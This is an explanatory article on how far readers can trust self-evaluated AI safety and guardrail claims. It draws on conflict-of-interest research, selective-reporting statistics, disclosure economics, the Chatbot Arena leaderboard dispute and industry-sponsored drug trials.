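# Credibility of Safety Claims When One Party Builds, Tests and Publishes

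## The three roles behind a safety claim

Companies and researchers who work on AI safety often publish safety claims, which are public statements that a tool or system prevents, detects or is free of some harm, usually backed by a test result. A typical claim is that a program stops 99% of attempts to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. Very often the people who built the program also designed the test, ran it and wrote up the result, which makes the test a self-evaluation. Small independent labs and young companies rely on self-evaluations more than most, and their customers usually have little other evidence.

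A safety claim involves three roles. The builder makes the tool and decides what it is for. The tester chooses the test, runs it and scores the answers. The publisher decides which results to release, how to word them and how much of the data to include. When different people hold these roles, the tester has no product to protect and the publisher can send a weak study back. When one party holds all three, no outsider looks at the work before readers do.

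### Whose test it is

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards bodies. A first-party test is done by whoever provides the thing being tested, a category that in the glossary includes designers, owners, investors and promoters. A second-party test is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a customer, a consumer group or a regulator acting for the public. A third-party test is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

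Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a test is still first-party if a lab pays a consultant to run it and controls the work. Writers on AI often use the terms differently. For example, *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses "second-party" for any test that the developer contracts out. The ISO/IEC sense is more useful because it depends on whose interest the tester serves, which a contract can hide.

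The glossary also separates independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A party can be independent without being impartial. A rival vendor, for example, is free of the builder's control and would meet the definition of a third party, but it would benefit if the product failed.

### Money, reputation and belief

The US Institute of Medicine defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest may sway a person's judgement about a primary one. A tester's primary interest is telling users the truth about the tool. The secondary interest may be financial, such as a salary, shares or a sale that depends on the result. It may also be reputational, because the builder's name is on the tool, or intellectual, because someone who has spent a year on an idea would like it to be right. Even an unpaid researcher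 can have these last two interests.

Medical researchers have argued for years over whether non-financial interests count as conflicts of interest. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) covered 206 articles and found that 96% treated them as real conflicts. The figure reflects opinions, many of them from editorials, and is little evidence of how large the bias is. Bero and Grundy (2016), the main dissenters, worry in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that the wide definition draws attention away from money, where the evidence of bias is strongest. They mention a 2005 tobacco case in which a Scottish judge thought the unpaid experts, who had spent their careers on the subject, were more biased than those paid by the tobacco company.

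Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict from a mere interest: a conflict can in principle be removed, it pushes results in a predictable direction, and its influence can spread well beyond one person. A scientist's training fails the first rule, and a general desire for fame fails the second, since one can become famous on either side of a question. An inventor who tests the invention meets both, because somebody else could run the test and the inventor clearly hopes the invention will pass. The third rule is in doubt, since a lone researcher has no sponsor's budget to spread the message. So even on the narrow view, the unpaid builder of a safety tool looks much more conflicted than an ordinary scientist with opinions.

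Conflicts of interest differ in how easily others can deal with them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts, and concedes that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. A reader can look up who owns shares in a company but has no similar record of who is attached to their own idea.

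### Who holds all three roles

The simplest case is the one-person project. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a free tool for screening the actions of AI agents, with commercial licences on request. One independent researcher wrote the tool, labelled its 300 main test cases and assembled 630 more. Small nonprofits sell nothing, but their donors like to hear that a grant produced something that works. A startup that sells a safety filter has the plainest motive, because it uses the detection figure on its website to sell the filter.

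Firms that sell tests of other people's filters can also fill all three roles, though less obviously. They build the test, and they usually run it and publish the findings too. Unlike firms that sell filters, they benefit from finding more holes, because frightened customers then need them more. A firm that sells both the test and a filter has a reason to report that every filter leaks except its own.

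### How a guardrail works

The tool in most of these claims is a guardrail, which is software that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI model for harmful text. It gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be harmful, and blocks the text if the score is at or above a threshold.

The score can come from a classifier, typically a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, or from hand-written rules. Yang's tool, for instance, checks each command that an agent proposes against 170 rules and can refer unclear cases to a language model. It has two verdicts between "allow" and "block": a warning and a request for review.

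A guardrail can fail in two ways, so evaluating it takes two numbers: the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items it catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Neither is enough alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate.

Take an invented example. A lab of four people builds a filter for attack prompts, meaning messages that try to make a chatbot break its rules. The lab reports that the filter caught 970 of 1,000 attack prompts and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. The detection rate is 97% and the false alarm rate is 1%. Both depend on the threshold, and the same filter might have given any of these results (also invented):

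| Threshold | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 988 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 970 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 921 | 2 |

The share of blocked prompts that are attacks depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. A million prompts then include 1,000 attacks, of which the filter catches 970 (97%), and 999,000 harmless prompts, of which it flags 9,990 (1%). Only about 9% of the 10,960 blocked prompts are attacks, which may surprise a customer who read the "97%" and "1%" figures.

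### What the four people decided

Nobody in the lab need have miscounted. But the four made at least six decisions before they had anything to count.

The lab also picked the attacks used in the test. Suppose 800 came from public collections that the lab had studied while building the filter, and 200 were new to it. If the filter caught 796 of the familiar attacks and 174 of the new ones, the total is still 970, but the detection rate on new attacks is 87%. The 200 new attacks are a held-out test, meaning the builder did not see or use them during development, and they are a much better guide to how the filter will perform after it is sold.

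The team also wrote the labels, which require judgment because a question about how locks work may come from a burglar or from someone locked out. If the team reviews the 30 misses and decides that 15 of them were harmless, the score rises from 97% to 98.5% (970 of 985), even though the filter has not changed. Each of the 15 decisions may be right, but people review their failures more carefully than their successes, and a second look at the 970 catches might have removed some of those too.

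If the lab chose the 0.5 threshold after seeing the scores for these same 2,000 prompts, it chose the setting that suited this test, and the filter will probably do worse on new prompts. The comparison with rival tools raises a similar problem. The four chose which rivals to include, and they may have run them at default settings while using the best setting for their own filter.

The choice of when to stop testing is easier to overlook. If the filter truly catches 96% of attacks, and the lab tests it on five separate sets of 1,000 and reports the best result, luck alone will raise that result to about 96.7% on average. More often, a lab patches the filter after each failure and retests it on the same prompts. Yang did this with the 630 extra cases and stated plainly that they therefore didn't test the filter on unseen material.

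Last, the four decided what to publish. Perhaps they also tried the filter on prompts in Portuguese, got a poor result, and left it out because the product is "for English". Publishing only some of the tests, measures or analyses is selective reporting, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell that it happened.

A result of 970 in 1,000 has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way from chance alone. Several of these decisions can move the figure by at least that much, and no margin of error accounts for them. None of the decisions requires dishonesty. Each step had more than one defensible option, and the people choosing had a good idea which one would help the result.

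### Why builders test their own tools

There are decent reasons for one party to build, test and publish. The builder already has the tool, the test machinery and the people who understand both, so a self-evaluation costs little and takes days, while an outside study requires a contract and a wait. A lab that changes its filter every two weeks could hardly commission a new study each time. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, says that self-assessment will often be the starting point, because a firm has access to the relevant material and internal methods were then more mature than external ones. NTIA also judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since firms may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

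Everyone else has a harder time getting access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and how researchers who probe without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Expertise is scarce too. Bauer and colleagues report a recurring observation that the people who know a subject best also have the most non-financial conflicts, so a search for someone with no stake tends to find someone who knows less. The person who built a new kind of guardrail may well be the best-qualified person to test it.

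As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require an outside test before a vendor sells an AI safety tool. California came closest to addressing this in September, when its governor signed two bills on outside assessment, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which takes effect on 1 January and which a California State Senate press release describes as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, bars anyone outside it from offering an AI audit. Neither law obliges a vendor of safety tools to hire an auditor.

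Illinois mandates an audit, but only for large frontier developers, the companies behind the most advanced models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these companies must retain an independent auditor every year from 2028 at the earliest. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, not whether a claim such as a four-person lab's 97% catch rate for its attack filter is accurate. The industry group NetChoice (2026) objected, testifying that recognised standards and certified auditors for such work do not exist.

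The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that an AI system still counts as a "safety component" if its failure would endanger health and safety. That might cover a filter on a medical device but probably not one on a shopping assistant.

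China comes closest to requiring a test before sale. Article 23 of its 2017 Cybersecurity Law, in New America's *Translation* (2019), requires specialised cybersecurity products to pass a certification or inspection before they can be sold. According to the EU SME Centre, the official catalogue lists 34 network security products, including web application firewalls. It is unclear whether a filter for chatbot prompts belongs on that list.

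### How much a lab can show

A builder who keeps all three roles can still let outsiders check the work through open data, which means publishing the test items, raw outputs, labels and code. Labs publish these in many combinations, and each combination lets outsiders check something different.

| What the lab publishes | What an outsider can do with it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Summary scores | Check the arithmetic | How the lab got them |
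| Test items and labels | Judge the difficulty, dispute labels, run other tools on the same prompts | Which items the filter missed |
| Raw outputs: the score for every prompt | Recount, try other thresholds, study the misses | Whether the product on sale gives the same outputs |
| Code | Rerun the scoring and look for errors | The behaviour of any trained model inside the filter |
| Model weights: the numbers that make up a trained model | Run the filter on new attacks | Tests that the lab tried and dropped |
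| A log of every run, abandoned ones included | Count the attempts behind the best result | Runs that nobody entered in the log |

An outsider with the hypothetical lab's items, labels and raw outputs could do a reanalysis, which means analyzing the same data again. They would soon find the gap between familiar and new attacks if the lab had marked where each prompt came from. A replication involves collecting new data, so the outsider would need access to the filter, either through its weights or an account with the vendor.

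Openness has drawbacks for a small lab. Attackers can study published weights for weaknesses, and once test items are public, the next builder can tune a filter to them. Some trade groups told NTIA that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments.

The log is the rarest item in the table and the only one that bears directly on selective reporting, but the lab writes it about itself. A preregistration, a public and dated record of the test plan made before the results are known, makes it harder to leave things out. If the plan included prompts in Portuguese and the announcement omits them, a reader can ask what happened.

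## How much a self-reported result should change a reader's mind, and how much it does

How far customers should believe a lab's self-reported score depends a lot on how many tests the lab ran before it chose one to publish. Announcements seldom include that number, and few customers will ever see a log of the lab's test runs.

### The best of ten tests

Suppose the four-person lab now has a weaker filter, with a true catch rate of 80%, and tests it on 100 attack prompts. The result will vary by chance, because some sets of 100 contain more of the prompts that the filter misses. The standard deviation measures the typical size of this variation and equals √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true rate p and n prompts. Here it is 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so a single honest test will land between 76% and 84% about two times in three.

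Suppose the lab tests the filter on ten such sets and publishes the best result. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The published score will therefore average about 86% (80 + 1.54 × 4), even though the filter catches 80%.

Real test sets also differ in difficulty. One may hold crude attacks that have circulated for years, and another attacks disguised as computer code. Suppose the filter's true detection rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 8 points around the same average of 80%. Independent variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(4² + 8²), or about 8.9 points. The best score from ten sets now averages about 94%.

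| Sets tested | Average best score, equally hard sets | Average best score, sets of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 85% |
| 5 | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | 86% | 94% |
| 20 | 87% | 97% |

These figures assume that the results are independent and that the lab doesn't disclose the sets it didn't choose. They also don't account for the 100% limit on scores. Using a curve that stays within that limit lowers the 94% to about 92%.

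Larger test sets solve only part of this problem. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the best of ten equally hard sets averages 82%, which is little cause for concern. But if the sets vary in difficulty, the best of ten still averages about 92%, because an easy set stays easy at any size. The reported margin of error doesn't reveal the problem either. For a score of 94% on 100 prompts, it runs from about 89% to 99%, which excludes the true value.

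### From a score to a belief

A reader who wants to know whether the tool is any good can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, after settling on three numbers. Suppose that 30% of tools like this one are good, that a good tool passes a given test 95% of the time, and that a bad one passes 5% of the time.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 such tools are good. If each takes one test and its maker reports the result either way, 285 good tools and 35 bad ones pass. A reported pass should therefore raise the reader's belief that a tool is good from 30% to 285 in 320, or about 89%.

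If each maker instead tests its tool ten times in private and announces a pass if it gets one, practically all 300 good tools will have a pass to announce. A bad tool fails all ten attempts with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the other 40% of bad tools, 281 of them, will also have a pass. Only 300 of the 581 announcements are for good tools, so an announcement raises a reader's belief that a tool is good to only about 52%.

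Even a few hidden attempts make a pass much weaker evidence. After a pass, the reader's probability that the tool is good should be 81% if there were two hidden attempts, 65% if there were five, and 32% if there were fifty, which is barely above the 30% the reader started with. A reader who thinks that one attempt and ten are equally likely should end up at about 65%. The 30% starting point is arbitrary, but the strength of the evidence does not depend on it. A pass from a single attempt multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 19, while a pass picked from ten attempts multiplies them by about 2.5.

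If the maker had published all ten results, with one pass and nine failures, the reader could be almost certain that the tool was bad. The same pass can therefore justify 89% confidence that the tool is good, 52% confidence, or almost none.

The calculation treats the ten attempts as independent, which understates how much a pass should count in the maker's favor, because ten tests of one filter tend to give the same result. If they always did, the nine extra attempts would give a bad tool no extra chances to pass, and a pass would still mean an 89% chance that the tool is good. In real cases the chance is between 52% and 89%, and a reader usually can't tell where in that range it falls.

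A reader can sometimes learn more from a lab's best result than from a single test. The best of ten equally hard sets averages 86%, which is six points too high, but its standard deviation is about 2.3 points, compared with 4 for a single test. A reader who knows that the lab ran ten sets can subtract the six points and get a more precise estimate than one test would give.

*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this happens by comparing the highest results from a larger batch with the same number of results taken at random. Whether selection helps the reader depends on the reverse hazard rate of the data, which is the probability density at a given value divided by the probability of a result at or below it. Where quality shifts all results up or down by the same amount, selection always helps the reader if the logarithm of that rate curves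 downwards, as it does for a bell curve, and always harms the reader if it curves upwards. Selection therefore harms the reader when results follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. The best of ten draws from that distribution is about 25% more spread out than a single draw.

The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the everyday example of an examiner who lets a candidate choose the questions from a larger batch. The examiner may learn a lot from the answers, but needs to know how large the batch was. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), which reports a laboratory experiment on selected samples, recounts related earlier theory in which a researcher's manipulation may or may not hurt the person judging the work, depending on how much that person gives up by accepting or how sceptical they are to begin with. In these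 models the reader knows that selection is possible and allows for it. A reader who instead takes the 86% at face value gets no benefit from the smaller spread.

### What silence tells a reader

Customers may be able to infer the results of unpublished tests. Economists have a well-known argument that they can, usually called unravelling, which goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

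In a hypothetical market, five vendors sell filters that catch 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of attacks. Each vendor knows its own figure and can either publish it, with proof, or say nothing. If all five say nothing, buyers assume the average, 79%, so the three vendors above 79% do better by publishing. Buyers then assume the remaining two filters average 65%, so the vendor at 70% publishes too. That leaves only the vendor at 60%, and buyers can work out its figure even if it says nothing. On this argument, a disclosure law is unnecessary because buyers treat silence as bad news and vendors know it.

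The argument holds only if vendors cannot lie, publication is free, buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and buyers know that the vendor has a figure to publish. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows what happens without the last condition. Suppose only half of vendors have tested their filters, and that testing is unrelated to quality. A silent vendor may be hiding a bad result or may have no result. Vendors with 80% or more still publish. Those with 70% and 60% stay silent, as do the untested vendors, and buyers rate every silent vendor at 75%, the average for the group. The two weak vendors gain at the expense of the untested ones, some of which have excellent filters.

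The reader of a safety claim is usually in the position Dye describes. If the lab did not preregister its tests and reports no result for, say, prompts in Portuguese, it may have got a poor result or never run the test.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, is more hopeful about readers. In Henry's model, a biased party privately decides how much research to do, then chooses which verifiable results to report. Readers suspect that a party reporting few results is hiding bad ones. To satisfy them, the party does more research than it would have done under observation and publishes everything, which leaves it strictly worse off than if readers could have watched. Society may gain from the extra research, so a law that forces disclosure can do harm by removing the party's reason to do it. Henry also finds cases in which the party does withhold results, and such a law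 looks better in those cases.

The full-disclosure result applies to guardrails only if customers have a rough idea of how many tests a lab would find worth running. In a drug trial, the cost of each patient helps readers estimate that number. An extra automated run of a text filter costs very little, so a lab could run three tests or three hundred, and customers of these tools are probably closer to Dye's buyers than to Henry's readers.

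### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

The number of private attempts rarely becomes public. The best-documented exception in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model then converts the votes into scores. Companies advertise a high ranking much as a filter vendor advertises a detection rate.

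In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the anonymous models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025. They found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten over the three months, and academic labs had none.

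It is harder to say how much this helps a company. The paper simulates the effect but gives two different sizes for it, about 100 points from ten versions in a summary of the findings and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. The team's test on the live site is better evidence. They entered the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four rival models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine rivals in between.

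LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. LMArena estimates that 50 private tests add around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, likewise puts the effect at a tenth of what the paper claimed. LMArena also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for.

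LMArena is right that the margins overlap, but that means the 17-point gap is probably luck, and a company benefits from luck when it enters many versions and publishes the best. The margins in that experiment were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. By the arithmetic used for the filter, the best of 27 identical entries would score roughly 20 points too high. That is well short of 100 points but still enough to pass several rivals, though more votes would reduce the error.

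The operator is right that a model on the leaderboard keeps collecting votes after release, so the effect of a lucky start fades. The reader of a vendor's announcement is much worse off, because nobody updates a 97% result on a vendor's website by testing the model on new prompts.

LMArena also argued that a company gives the public a better model by picking its best version. That holds only if the public gets the version that earned the score. Meta had customised the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to the site separately.

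Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. LMArena was defending its product. The dispute led to a partial remedy. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

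Outsiders seldom learn how many versions of a model a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, asked how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being good evidence. The answer depends on how similar the versions are. Related versions tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores differ less by chance. In the paper's examples, choosing the best of 27 related versions inflates a score as much as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones would.

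They then examined 394 claims of the form "this model beats the one ranked just below it" on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically supported, even if nobody had hidden anything. One of the other three loses its support if the company privately tried as few as three versions.

A customer can also ask how many tries a filter that truly catches 80% would need for an even chance of scoring 90% at least once. It would need more than a hundred on equally hard sets of 100 prompts, but about five if the sets vary in difficulty as in the earlier example.

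### What readers do with a disclosure

Most of the evidence on how readers actually discount self-reported results comes from medicine, where journals have long disclosed who paid for a study.

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. According to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, each doctor read short summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. The researchers wrote nine versions for each drug, combining three levels of rigour with three endings: no mention of funding, funding by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or funding by a company that also employed the lead author as a consultant. They assigned the versions to doctors at random.

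Study design affected the doctors' scores more than funding did. The odds of a higher score for rigour were nearly eight times as great for the strongest design as for the weakest, and the odds of greater willingness to prescribe were nearly five times as great. Compared with company funding, NIH funding roughly doubled the odds of a higher score for rigour, for confidence in the result and for willingness to prescribe. Part of that difference may reflect extra trust in the NIH, which funds only a small share of proposals, rather than distrust of the company. Scores on a seven-point scale also can't be converted into the odds used in the earlier calculation, so the study can't show whether the doctors discounted by the right amount.

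Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, argued in an accompanying editorial that readers shouldn't have discounted at all. He thought they should judge a trial by its design, data quality and fairness of reporting, whoever paid for it. This would be good advice if readers could see all of those things, but a summary can describe an excellent design and leave out disappointing results. The funder's identity is one of the few clues to how likely such an omission is.

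Other readers have reacted much less. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), a randomized trial with Dutch psychiatrists, a funding disclosure made no difference to how reliable or relevant they found a trial of an imaginary drug, although psychiatrists' stated attitudes to the industry suggested it would. They were more critical when the result was positive. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. Even journal reviewers gave the same ratings with and without disclosures of authors' conflicts of interest, according to a Carnegie Mellon University announcement by Maderer (2019).

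Patients learn from disclosures, but it is unclear whether they act on them. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, reported a field experiment with mailed disclosures. The letters informed patients, but the team concluded that disclosure was no cure-all if the aim was for patients to allow for a doctor's possible bias. Together, these studies suggest that a line saying "we tested this ourselves" will make some readers more careful and have no effect on many others.

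### When disclosure backfires

A disclosure may also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins, and Cain's thesis of the same title gives the fullest account. The 147 students were either estimators, who guessed the value of each of six jars and earned more for accuracy, or advisers, who could examine the jars closely and then suggest a value. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, so they needed the advice.

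In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those two, the estimator could read about this incentive in a note under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average over the six jars | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
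|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another four dollars. Estimators discounted the advice slightly more, but by less than $2.50, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who expect their advice to be discounted exaggerate to make up for it, and that advisers who have issued a warning feel freer to mislead.

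Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but errors still grew, partly because the guesses were more scattered. A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem by giving everyone fuller information. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average price of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $204,000.

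Sunita Sah's 2019 direct replication of the house study again found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but that it had little or no effect on the people they advised. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers took the norm to be "clients first" and increased it where they took the norm to be self-interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less impressed by the favourable experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

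A lab that builds a filter has less freedom than these advisers did, because it can't simply write down a higher number. But it chooses the test set, the threshold and when to stop testing, and it might feel freer to make those choices in its own favor once it has labeled the results "internal evaluation". This is a guess, since no one in these experiments was selling software.

In another experiment in Cain's thesis, Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Their answers shifted strongly toward the suggestion. Warning the students made no significant difference, even when they were told outright that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an answer that was too high. A customer who has read "97%" may also find it hard to imagine that the true figure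 is 80%, despite any caveats in the small print.

### Whether openness earns trust

NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, drew a different lesson from Kesselheim's results, which was that drug companies might win more trust by sharing their data and methods more systematically. Research on open-science badges, symbols that journals print on papers whose authors have shared data or materials, offers some support. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists Among Undergraduates, Scientists, and the Public?* (Schneider, Rosman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 250 to 270 people each. Students and scientists trusted authors with badges more than authors without them. Members of the public trusted authors less when badges were visibly missing, but the study did not show that they trusted authors with badges more than authors whose papers made no mention of badges.

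*Open Science and Public Trust in Science* (Rosman and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the case of a vendor. It combined a survey and an experiment, each with more than 500 people in Germany. Open practices raised trust, though less consistently in the experiment than in the survey. The study found no evidence that openness could make up for people's distrust of privately funded research. A vendor who publishes all its data may therefore still face much of the suspicion it faced before, even from readers who could now check the result. Those who do trust the badge may be trusting too early, since it shows that the files are available even if no one has opened them.

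## Clinical trials paid for by the product's maker

The sponsorship effect is the difference between the results of studies that a product's maker pays for and the results of other studies. How much readers should discount a maker's own results depends on the size of this effect. The best measurements of it come from medicine, where companies, governments and universities often test the same drugs and most published reports name the funder.

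*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes how drug companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials, often with independent academics among the named authors. By Sismondo's figures, 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to firms that run trials for a fee, rather than to independent researchers as grants. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, calls for trial reports to specify the funder's role. One of its model examples comes from a Merck trial in which the company took part in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing. This arrangement is close to a small AI lab's self-evaluation, though the drug company has a far larger budget.

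### The size of the effect

The most complete measurement is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical research. The review gathered 75 papers that each compared manufacturers' trials with trials funded in other ways. By Sismondo's count, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The searches ended in 2015 and Cochrane appears not to have updated the review since, so the figures describe trials that are now more than ten years old.

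The main results are risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of one group with some feature divided by the share of another group with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Sponsored trials compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
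|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is the largest of the five but the least informative. It rests on four papers and is consistent with sponsored trials reporting favourable safety results anywhere from a third less often than other trials to nearly three times as often.

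An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin and colleagues, 2003), reported a higher figure, an odds ratio of 4.05. Odds are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones, so if independent trials split 50 to 50, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that about 80 of every 100 sponsored trials are favourable. The newer estimate of 64 is lower, but by less than a direct comparison of 1.27 and 4.05 would suggest.

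Not all studies find this effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgery, of which five found it and six did not. In cardiovascular medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023) found no link between industry funding and the size of a treatment's effect. But only 12% of the trials it examined had no industry funding, and its authors acknowledge that they may have missed a link for that reason.

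Lundh and colleagues also compared how well researchers had run the trials. The standard checklist for risk of bias covers whether the order of treatments was truly random, whether staff could guess the next patient's treatment, how many patients dropped out and whether the report omits outcomes. Sponsored trials did no worse on any of these, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which drug.

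So the checklist does not explain the favourable results. It has no standard item for whether the rival drug was given at a sensible dose, or whether the company has other, unpublished trials of the same drug. The bias probably enters before patients enrol or after the trial ends. The finding on omitted outcomes also calls for caution, because someone grading a published article often can't tell what was left out. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias in its own right.

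### Choosing the opponent and the dose

A company can make its drug look better by testing it against a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview that found most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment), another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Better results than a placebo show that a drug has an effect, but not whether a doctor should prescribe it instead of a treatment already on the market.

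Trials that compare a sponsor's drug with a rival's also leave plenty of room for bias. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres and colleagues took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another, replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and masked the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had funded each trial then judged which drug had come out ahead, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's.

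Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which drug's maker had paid, so some of them must have misled their readers. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009) pooled 78 studies and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. These findings support the first two claims in the joking title of a 2006 paper, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, and contradict the third.

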